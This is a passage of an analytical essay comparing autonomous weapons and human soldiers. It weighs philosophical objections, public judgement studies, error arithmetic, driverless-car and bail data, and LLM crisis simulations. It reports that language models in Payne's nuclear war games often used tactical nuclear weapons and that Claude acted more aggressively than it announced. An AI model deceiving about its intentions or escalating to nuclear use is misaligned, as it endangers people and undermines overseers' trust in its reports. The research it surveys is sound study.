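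Dombrovszki finds a double standard throughout the debate about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. People worry that hackers will take over the weapons, but a hacked car can also kill. They doubt that a weapon can tell a fighter from a civilian, yet expect a car to understand a police officer's hand signals and cope with drivers who break the rules. When a car kills someone, philosophers discuss whether its manufacturer or its owner should be responsible, but many of them treat the same uncertainty about weapons as a reason for a ban. He says he isn't arguing for the weapons, only that objections should apply equally to both.

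He is right about responsibility. If courts and insurers can decide who is responsible for what a self-driving car does, governments could in principle do the same for an autonomous weapon. He is less convincing about the battlefield. He argues that everybody has an interest in keeping the difference between soldiers and civilians clear, but a suicide bomber in an ordinary family car depends on hiding it, whereas few drivers try to deceive a self-driving car. He also says that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones and so would probably not endanger civilians, but a weapon at a checkpoint on a public road could endanger them.

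Even if the charge of double standards is fair, it doesn't show which standard should change. Someone persuaded by Dombrovszki could become more tolerant of autonomous weapons or more suspicious of self-driving cars.

### Whether a machine can respect the person it kills

Sparrow's later objection, in *Robots and Respect*, would apply even to a weapon that shot only lawful targets. He takes it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that whatever we do to someone intentionally must be aimed at him "as a subject", even in war. A soldier who holds fire because someone is a civilian recognises something about that person. Sparrow thinks this relation to the person is missing when a machine chooses the target, because in a sense nobody has decided that the target should die.

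He admits that this works only if we regard the machine as the killer, and we could instead regard it as a tool of the officer who sends it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and someone who lays a mine can't know who will step on it. If they can stand in the right relation to those they kill, so can an officer who uses an autonomous weapon.

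Sparrow therefore relies on a more modest argument, that using these weapons expresses contempt. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the disrespect it shows. What counts as mutilation depends on custom, but the duty to respect the dead doesn't rest on custom alone. Sparrow cites a survey in which people were very hostile to letting robots kill, and thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him "like vermin".

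Simpson and Müller, however, expect this feeling to fade as people get used to robots, as it did with artillery and, on a much smaller scale, with supermarket self-service checkouts. In an interview with Ethics & International Affairs (2016), Sparrow agreed that it might. He pointed out that submarines became acceptable, although many people had once thought them profoundly unethical, and that poison gas did not. He wants people to establish the custom against autonomous weapons now, before armies come to depend on them.

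The interviewer asked whether saving more noncombatants would justify the weapons. Sparrow replied that firebombing a kindergarten would be wrong even if it ended a war sooner and saved lives overall. The example shows that good results can't justify every method, but the firebombers would be killing children on purpose, while the army with the safer gun is trying to kill fewer innocent people. To justify the extra deaths from a ban, Sparrow would need to explain why the disrespect was so serious, and public distaste alone doesn't seem enough.

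### A bargain between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues try to provide a firmer basis by arguing that each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who obey the laws of war, and gains permission to attack them in return. Soldiers don't literally agree to this exchange, but it explains why a lawful attack doesn't wrong its target, whichever side he is on.

They argue that a soldier can make this bargain only with someone who has duties and understands the value of a life. We learn what other people's lives mean to them partly by having plans of our own and knowing that we will die. A machine has no such experience, so soldiers can't give it permission to kill them. An officer who has that permission can't pass it on to a machine, just as an accountant with permission to read a client's papers can't send them to another firm. The machine would therefore wrong every soldier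 it killed, even if it attacked only lawful targets.

Skerker and colleagues' objection applies to machines that could follow the laws of war at least as well as people, by making fewer factual mistakes and reacting faster, but without understanding why the laws matter. It doesn't apply to a machine that was a full moral agent, or to a simple weapon such as a gun with a speed threshold, which they accept is only a tool of the person who uses it. They don't say whether the wrong outweighs the lives that the machines they object to might save.

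The bargain is imaginary, so we can ask what soldiers would accept. A soldier who thought he might one day have to surrender could prefer an enemy machine that recognised 99 surrenders in 100 to angry men who respected 90. Skerker and colleagues would say his preference doesn't matter, because a machine can't hold a permission to kill him. But he could give that permission to the officer who uses the machine, as they think he does when she fires a missile. They reject this because the machine picks the target itself. Much then depends on whether we describe the officer as killing with a machine or as handing the killing over to it, and that difference seems too slight to decide whether the dead soldier was wronged.

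### Whether a hateful killer shows more respect

Skerker and colleagues' account has the uncomfortable consequence that the sniper's hatred of his target doesn't make the killing a breach of the bargain, while a machine that shot the same man without hatred would breach it. The sniper is capable of acting for moral reasons, and on their account that capacity matters whether or not he uses it. They would exclude sociopaths who take sadistic pleasure in killing, but most people who hate are not sociopaths. They would also exclude children and trained dogs, which Baker's comparison treats more favourably.

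The sniper recognises that his target is a person, and may hate him for what he believes or has done, while a machine has no attitude to its target at all. This counts for something in the sniper's favour, but he doesn't respect his target, because respect involves giving some weight to the other person's interests. Someone can recognise a person without respecting him, as a torturer does when he uses his victim's hopes and fears against him.

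The machine doesn't respect its target either, but it can't despise him, so any contempt comes from the people who sent it. They may have chosen it because they thought the enemy deserved no better, or because it was less likely to shoot men who had surrendered. Choosing it for the second reason shows more concern for the enemy than knowingly sending the sniper would.

A human sniper might feel pity and spare someone he has orders to kill. That is a good reason to value his capacity for moral judgement, but the benefit is a life saved, so it should be counted when comparing harms. His capacity for pity does not mean that he shows more respect to the people he does kill.

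### How people judge soldiers and machines

To test whether the public judges people and machines by the same standards, César Hidalgo and four co-authors showed people in the United States descriptions of the same events with either a person or a machine responsible. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) puts the number of randomised experiments at more than 80. The resulting book, *How Humans Judge Machines*, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

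Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* gives the authors' simple model of the difference. Let H be the harm and I how intentional it seems. Then, roughly,

condemnation of a machine = k × H

condemnation of a person = H × I

where k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.5 and the harm is 8 out of 10. (These numbers are invented.) The machine scores 4 whatever happened. A person who seems to have caused the harm by accident, with I at 0.1, scores 0.8, and one who seems to have meant it, with I at 1, scores 8. According to City Journal's *Man Judging Machine*, people tend towards these two extremes, either treating a person's act as intentional or excusing it completely.

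The model fits the finding that people judge machines more harshly for accidents. In *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* (2021), Hidalgo reports that when someone gets physically hurt, people tend to see a machine as more harmful than a human who does the same thing. But Hidalgo found that people rated bias as slightly more harmful and less moral when it came from a human. One possible explanation is that they suspect a biased person of being biased on purpose.

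The public might forgive a tired soldier who shot a family by mistake at a checkpoint but demand the removal of an autonomous gun that did the same, even if the gun made half as many mistakes. A government that ignored this reaction might not be able to keep the gun in service. But predicting the reaction doesn't show that it is justified. An accurate survey in the past would have found that many people approved of punishments we now consider barbaric.

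It may be partly reasonable to judge people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A person's intentions help us predict what he will do next and decide whether he deserves punishment, and an autonomous gun has no intentions. But one accident tells us little about a gun, just as one hallucination tells us little about a malaria drug. Someone who judges a gun by its outcomes should count how many people it shoots over thousands of encounters and compare that with what soldiers do in the same place.

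People also judged machines differently when Zhang and colleagues changed how human-like the machines seemed. If a manufacturer could make its gun seem less blameworthy by giving it a name and a voice, that change in opinion would not be evidence about whether an army should use the gun.

Public opinion matters more to Sparrow's argument about respect, because whether an act is an insult depends partly on whether people see it as one. Skerker and colleagues still warn against treating surveys as decisive here. A survey may show that people would feel insulted if an enemy sent a machine to kill them, but not how many civilian lives an army should sacrifice to avoid that insult.

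## Calculating and measuring which agent does less harm

An army choosing between soldiers and autonomous guns for its checkpoints needs to estimate how many people each would wrongly harm, whatever weight it gives to motive and blame. Simple arithmetic shows what that estimate depends on. Studies of driving, bail, judging and simulated war provide a few of the numbers, but none covers checkpoints.

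### Unlawful orders and the break-even point

The expected number of wrongful acts at one post in a month is roughly

p + r × c

where p is the chance that the guard does something wrong without an order, whether by mistake or on purpose, r is the chance that somebody gives an unlawful order, and c is the chance that the guard obeys it.

Suppose p is 1% for a soldier and 0.5% for a gun, and that soldiers obey 90% of unlawful orders while guns obey all of them. These figures are invented. The table gives the expected wrongful acts per month across 1,000 posts, with an extra column for an army in which half the soldiers refuse unlawful orders.

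| Chance of an unlawful order (r) | Soldiers, 90% obey | Soldiers, 50% obey | Guns, all obey |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1% | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| 5% | 55 | 35 | 55 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 105 |

If nobody ever gives an unlawful order, the guns do half as much harm. Each extra percentage point of r adds ten wrongful acts with guns on duty but only nine with soldiers, so the guns' advantage shrinks until r reaches 5%. The break-even point is the difference in p divided by the difference in c:

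r = (1% − 0.5%) ÷ (100% − 90%) = 5%

When half the soldiers refuse, the difference in c grows to 50% and the break-even point falls to 1%. The compliance rates in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll game, 42% for people and 93% for GPT-4, would also give a break-even point of about 1%.

A 1% chance each month adds up to about 11% over a year, and a 5% chance to about 46%. The same gun could therefore be safer than a soldier in a country where officers hardly ever give criminal orders, and more dangerous under a government that gives them every year. The trade-off disappears if the machine refuses unlawful orders more often than the soldier. A law-following gun that obeyed only 20% of them would do less harm than the soldiers in every row of the table.

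The formula treats all wrongful acts as equally bad, but obeying a wrongful order usually does more harm than making a mistake. A frightened soldier shoots at one car, while a guard with orders to shoot at every car after dark may shoot at ten. If each obeyed order did ten times the harm of a wrongful act committed without orders, the break-even points would fall to 0.5% and 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that r, the rate of unlawful orders, is the same for soldiers and autonomous guns. An officer who expects some of his soldiers to refuse, or to testify against him later, may never give the order. Suppose r is 2% with soldiers on duty, which means 28 wrongful acts per 1,000 posts. At the same r, there would be 25 with guns. But if officers gave slightly more unlawful orders because guns always obey, the guns would lose their advantage once r passed 2.3%. Records that nobody can edit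 might lower r again.

Of the three numbers, r is the hardest to estimate. An army can measure p on a test range and get some idea of c from exercises, but r depends on what a future government will order, which an army cannot learn from any trial.

### Mistakes that arrive together

Two armies can average the same number of wrongful acts per month but have very different worst months. Setting aside unlawful orders, suppose an army has 100 posts whose soldiers commit wrongful acts independently of one another, and on average one of them does so each month. The chance of ten or more wrongful acts in the same month is below one in ten million.

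Now suppose 100 guns run the same program, and each month there is a 0.5% chance that something, such as an unusual fog or a bad software update, triggers a fault in all of them. Together they average only half a wrongful act a month, but these acts come 100 at a time, about once every 200 months.

The guns have an 89% chance of going their first two years without an incident, and an army could easily mistake that record for proof of safety. Over ten years, unless someone finds the fault first, there is a 45% chance of at least one month with 100 wrongful acts.

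If only deaths count, the guns are still the better choice, because they kill half as many people in the long run. But shooting 100 cars in one night could restart a war that a ceasefire had stopped, while 100 shootings spread over several years probably wouldn't.

### Requiring two agents to agree

Armies often guard against individual failures by requiring two people to agree. Suppose two soldiers at a post must both decide to fire, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to do so in a given month. If their failures are independent, the chance that they wrongly fire that month is at most 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. The rule doesn't help with two identical autonomous guns, because they make the same errors, so the chance stays at 0.5%. A pair of soldiers is therefore at least 50 times less likely to fire wrongly than a pair of guns, even though one soldier is twice as likely to do so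 as one gun.

Requiring two soldiers to agree before firing is less effective against unlawful orders. If each soldier independently obeys 90% of them, both will obey 81%. Either soldier can also block a shot that would have stopped a bomber. If each wrongly holds fire in 5% of real attacks, again independently, the pair will fail to fire in nearly 10%.

But soldiers at the same post are rarely independent. Let β be the share of one guard's wrongful acts that the other guard would join or repeat. The chance that the two-agent rule fails is then about β × p. If β is 20% for soldiers, the rule fails 0.2% of the time, 20 times as often as it would with independent soldiers. If the army could also reduce β to 20% for its guns by buying the two at each post from different makers, the rule would fail only 0.1% of the time. With these values of p, the guns do better as long as their β is less than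 twice the soldiers'.

### Shared cultures and different makers

The same corrections change the comparison for all 100 posts. Suppose the soldiers belong to ten units of ten posts each, and a tenth of their wrongful acts come from a cause that involves a whole unit, such as the custom of blooding. Suppose also that the army could buy its guns from ten makers whose products never share a fault.

| Who guards the 100 posts | Average wrongful acts a month | Chance of ten or more in a month | Chance of 100 in a month |
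|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent soldiers | 1 | under 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| Soldiers in ten units | 1 | about 1% | practically zero |
| Identical guns | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Guns from ten makers | 0.5 | 4.9% | practically zero |

If soldiers share even a little culture, ten wrongful acts in a month are twice as likely with them as with identical guns. Buying the guns from ten makers instead of one makes such a month about ten times more common, because any of ten faults could then disable a tenth of the guns, but it almost rules out a month in which every gun fails. An army that fears one catastrophic night should therefore want a variety of machines, while an army that can't tolerate even ten shootings in a month might prefer a single design and spend the savings on testing it.

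Language models from different makers behave differently. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other party could get full compensation. In the basic version, OpenAI's GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

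Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons, asking each question five times. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 gave significantly different answers on how far to escalate a crisis, but none did on whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons. An army that bought two models to get different answers might therefore get them on one kind of decision but not on another.

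Copies of one model also gave different answers. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, partly because the researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that adds randomness. But at least four of the five agreed on 67% of the questions, so a second copy would often repeat the first copy's answer.

Failures can also be correlated when average error rates differ. One maker's gun could misidentify twice as many cars as another's, yet both could mistake the same trailer for a rocket launcher. To estimate β, testers would have to show both guns the same cars and count how often both misidentified the same one.

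### Driverless taxis

Driving has produced by far the most data for comparing people with machines at the same task. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
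|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while the taxis had about three. The improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 causing injuries compared with an expected 169. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. This pattern is consistent with the taxis driving carefully but being unable to do much about the human drivers behind them.

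The figures for human drivers come from police reports, and drivers don't report every crash. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of these crashes go unreported. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. An earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

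Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found much the same for injuries. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and finds 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. Crashes that a person would normally report to the police were 68% less frequent overall, with reductions ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, they were 4% more frequent than with human drivers, but the sample was small.

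Those figures depend on judgement. Companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, so the institute's researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that people would have reported only 22% of them. A stricter or more lenient judgement would have changed the 68% figure.

TechSpot adds that half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, and that nearly half its miles were without passengers. Empty taxis have nobody inside to injure, but that can't explain why, by Waymo's figures, crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%. Lower speeds may explain some of that drop. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests a comparison with cars of the same age that have driver-assistance systems. Those cars would be a more realistic alternative to a Waymo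 than the average car on the road, much as a soldier in a bunker is a more realistic alternative to an autonomous gun than a soldier at the roadside.

These studies mostly measure error. They also measure a little motive, since some human crashes come from drink, impatience or showing off, but they can't separate the two. In the formula, they are evidence about p but not about c, because nobody orders a taxi to run someone over. A low average also can't rule out a shared fault, because hundreds of millions of miles of mostly ordinary traffic include very few events that could affect the whole fleet at once.

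The Defense One article that warned of a "flash war" also described a harder case, in which self-driving cars eliminate 90% of road deaths but a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remain. The cars are clearly better if we count deaths. Relatives of the remaining victims would find that hard to accept, and engineers would have good reason to study those crashes first, but neither is a reason to return to human drivers and the deaths that the cars had eliminated.

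### Which defendants to release

An American judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends mainly on predicting whether the defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear in court, so it is a good test for a program that learns from past cases.

Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) deals with this problem partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. A strict judge and a lenient one therefore see similar defendants, and the behavior of those whom only the lenient judge releases shows what some of the defendants the strict judge jailed might have done.

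In one simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, following the program's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The program could achieve gains like these while also reducing racial disparities. These figures are estimates, not results from a court that let a program decide.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large American city where judges saw a program's recommendation and could override it. It compared each judge's results with what the program alone would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Overriding the program raised misconduct before trial by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

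The best 10% of judges, however, beat the program. They seem to have made good use of facts the program didn't have, and in a survey they gave more weight than the others to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to jail people who posed little risk after hearing that a different defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release. A soldier makes a similar mistake if he fires sooner because a friend died at the same spot last week.

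Both bail studies measure error, though some of that error reflects motive where judges were prejudiced. Their measure of error assumes that the program has the right goal. Both count rearrests, which are only a proxy for crime. A program could therefore predict arrests accurately in an over-policed neighbourhood and still be unfair to its residents. Neither study tests what judges or programs would do if a government told them to jail its opponents.

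### Sympathy in judges and in a language model

Motive is easier to isolate in an experiment. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave federal judges a fictional appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant.

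Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted it would matter more than the defendant's character. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, yet their written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that 91 law students did the opposite, following precedent and ignoring sympathy.

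In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy didn't. The researchers tried changing its instructions but could not get it to decide more like a judge.

Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version, so the exact size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. The pattern held up in later work. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which covers a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that he and his collaborators also tested judges and models on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made none.

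MacIntosh, who wanted robots to enforce the law without bias, might take these results as support. Posner and Saran, whom bankruptcy judge Norton and law professor Rapoport quote in their column, disagree. They argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. They also reason that if the model decides like students, and students are worse judges than professionals, the model must also be a worse judge than professionals.

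That conclusion doesn't follow, because professional judges may be better than students at many things and still be wrong to treat a likeable war criminal more leniently. The experiment also can't distinguish mercy from favouritism, since judges respond in both cases to something the law requires them to ignore. Posner also objects that the reasons AI judges give may not be what produced their decisions, but the human judges in this experiment had the same problem.

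The study measures the influence of one kind of motive and provides indirect evidence about obedience. A model that applies precedent regardless of what it might feel for the defendant can't be swayed by a sad story or a charming smile, but it may also be more likely to apply an unjust rule to a defendant who deserves pity. In the formula, this trait lowers p but could raise c, although applying a weak precedent in a fictional appeal is very different from obeying a criminal order.

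### Experts and models in a simulated crisis

Researchers have only simulations for comparing human and machine decisions in war. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. They then had to choose a response after learning that the weapon had malfunctioned and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models from that period played the same game by simulating whole teams of experts.

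Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the teams of human experts did, while GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. On the remaining actions, the differences were not all towards aggression. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless the other side fired first, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

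The simulated teams debated badly, maintaining what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change their decisions. Six advisers played by one model should therefore not count as six opinions, just as two identical guns don't satisfy the two-agent rule.

The game measures how closely models resemble experts, who could have been wrong. It can't measure error because it was designed to have no best move. It also includes a small test of how models respond to a principal's wishes. When the briefing included the president's priorities, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation third, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. This may or may not have been a reasonable reading of the priorities. The test didn't include an unlawful order, so it doesn't show whether the model would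 refuse one.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

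Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. In both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen something close to it, such as an expanded nuclear campaign. A malfunction does more harm when the agent's own choice is already extreme. The simple formula leaves this out because it uses a single value for p.

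Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

These results are alarming, but no human players took part, so they don't show that the models are more dangerous than people. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use high by historical standards, but leaders in real crises faced real deaths. People playing the same game might also have used nuclear weapons more freely than a real president would.

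The models were also deceptive. Once a crisis had become nuclear, Claude usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. But each model was playing a national leader in a contest that one side had to win, so the deception doesn't show that it had aims of its own. The study also doesn't measure obedience, because nobody was giving the models orders. A leader affects r, because a leader who chooses an unlawful attack gives the order that everyone below must decide whether to obey.

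A study by Jensen and colleagues, which used a much larger set of questions, found far less escalation. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of those GLM answers recommended threatening to use the weapons rather than using them. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

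Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of single answers. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 15 independent turns would do so at least once in about 25% of games. That is still far below the rates in Payne's simulation, where a rival could escalate too and a losing side could run out of time. An estimate of p from a questionnaire could therefore be badly wrong for a model in a long crisis.

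Jensen and colleagues changed only the country in their scenarios, and seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect bias or a sensible prediction of what suits a weaker state. The study has no correct answers to compare against, so it measures the models' tendencies rather than their errors. It also has no human comparison group. A test of obedience would need to give officers and models the same crisis and the same unlawful order, and count how many of each refused.

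## Combining people and machines, and what governments propose

An army can divide the decision to fire at a checkpoint between a soldier and an autonomous gun. Most proposals divide decisions this way, in the hope that the person and the machine will catch each other's mistakes. How well this works depends on which of them can start an attack, which can stop one, and what happens if nobody does anything.

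### Three ways to divide the decision

With machine advice, a program classifies an approaching car and a soldier decides whether to fire. Military writers call this a "human in the loop". With human supervision, the gun fires by itself unless a soldier stops it. With a machine veto, the soldier aims and fires, but a program can block the shot.

| What happens | Machine advice | Human supervision | Machine veto |
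|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier wants revenge on a harmless driver | He can ignore the advice and fire | He can't start a shot, but can let a mistaken one go ahead | The program blocks the shot if it recognises that the driver is harmless |
| The program mistakes a roof rack for a gun barrel | The soldier can hold fire if he checks | The soldier has to notice and react in time | Nobody fires unless the soldier makes a mistake too |
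| An officer orders them to shoot at every car after dark | The soldier can refuse | The soldier has to switch off the gun | The soldier can refuse, and the program may block the shot |
| A bomber approaches | The soldier may hesitate too long | The gun reacts fastest | The program may block a shot that would have saved lives |

A soldier who freezes or can't bear to fire kills nobody if the machine only advises him, but if he is supervising a gun that fires on its own, the same hesitation lets it shoot. Supervision also makes refusal harder, because the soldier has to switch off a weapon that his officer wants on. In Milgram's experiments, nearly everyone continued to the end when someone else gave the shocks.

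Letting a program veto a soldier's shots can reduce deaths even if the program is mediocre. In the invented figures used earlier, an average soldier shoots 20 harmless cars per 100,000 and an autonomous gun shoots 10. If a veto blocked 60% of the soldier's wrongful shots, eight cars would be hit. But he might take less care because he expected the program to catch his mistakes. If he tried to shoot 40 harmless cars, 16 would still be hit, more than the autonomous gun's 10.

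### Automation bias and time pressure

Machine advice protects drivers only if the soldier checks it. Suppose a program wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 harmless cars as attackers. A soldier who rejects 90% of these false alarms will shoot at five cars, while one who rejects only 20% will shoot at 40. In both cases, the army could truthfully say that a human made the decision.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured automation bias in a laboratory experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, in which 80 students monitored instruments during a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although it contradicted other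 instruments that the researchers had told them were completely reliable.

The students had little at stake, but members of the same team found similar errors among airline pilots. Brief training may not help much either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too heavily.

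The students could have caught the aid's mistakes by looking at another dial. A soldier with three seconds may not have time to look again, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute. The enemy sometimes sets the deadline, but an army can also create time pressure itself by giving each officer more recommendations than he can examine.

### Lavender in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza described such a case to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). They said a program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

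According to the officers, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then let staff rely on the list. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people by mistake, though the army didn't attack everyone on the list. The 90% accuracy figure also depends on what counts as a militant. One source said the program's training data had included civil defence workers, because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If so, the program's goal was misspecified before anyone began approving names.

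Other civilian deaths would have happened even if the program's list had been perfectly accurate. The officers said that commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that the army often bombed suspects at home with their families.

The Israeli army denied the central claim. In a statement to The Guardian, which also published the officers' accounts, it said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that an attack would comply with international law and army rules.

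These accounts are partly compatible, because software that combines intelligence records could also rank people. They conflict over how carefully officers checked the results. The sources were anonymous and few, but they described the procedure in detail and admitted their own part in it. The army described what its rules required, which doesn't establish what tired officers did with a long list. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected would be much better evidence.

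One officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." His first point supports Arkin's view that grief makes soldiers worse judges of whom to kill. But if the program's lack of emotion made killing easier for the people using it, that would undo some of the benefit of removing grief from the decision.

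Because a person approved each attack, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and a treaty limited to such weapons might not cover it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that governments should treat the software connecting sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would at least draw attention to how officers use the software's recommendations.

### A weapon that can only refuse

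In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Jason Scholz, an Australian defence scientist, and Jai Galliott, a military ethicist, propose a "minimally just" weapon. A person would still choose the target, but the weapon could veto the attack by diverting, destroying itself or not firing if it recognised something the law protects, such as a hospital marked with a red cross or a soldier who is surrendering.

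They contrast this with a "maximally just" machine, which would also have to work out which attacks were permissible or even required. That is much harder to build because it requires judgements about military advantage and expected civilian deaths. A minimally just weapon needs only a list of things it must not hit and some ability to recognise them. It could fail to recognise many of them and still be better than a weapon with no such restraint.

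This might have helped in Afghanistan in 2015, when the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, had given American forces the hospital's coordinates. A weapon programmed not to fire at those coordinates could have prevented the attack despite the crew's mistake.

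The veto would have needed the hospital's coordinates, however. American investigators found that the gunship had taken off early, before its crew had received the list of protected sites. A veto that relies on the same list could fail for the same reason. A program that recognised the hospital by sight would give a second chance to prevent the attack, if it could see the building's markings at night.

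At the checkpoint, the veto would stop a soldier from firing at a marked ambulance but would do little to protect a family in an ordinary car. Designers could add a rule against firing at any vehicle with a child in it, but bombers could then bring children. Bombers could also exploit the protection for ambulances by painting a red cross on a van. Pretending to be protected in order to kill an enemy is a war crime, but that won't deter a suicide bomber. Soldiers would reasonably demand a way to override the veto, and a soldier who wanted revenge could use it too.

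Unlike Arkin's governor, which would control a robot that proposes its own attacks, this restraint works against a person's intentions. It doesn't let a machine choose to kill anyone, so the philosophical objections to machines deciding who dies don't apply. There is no responsibility gap for the killings either, because a person chose each target and fired. If soldiers died because the weapon wrongly refused to fire, somebody would still have to answer for installing the restraint.

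### Robots that report crimes

A machine can also act against human wrongdoing without controlling a weapon. Arkin, for example, suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes.

Such a robot would raise q, the agent's estimate of the chance of getting caught. Only about half of the troops surveyed in Iraq said they would report a comrade for harming a civilian, whereas a robot has no comrades to protect. Unlike the helmet cameras that Brereton recommended, the robot could send an alert before anyone watches the recording.

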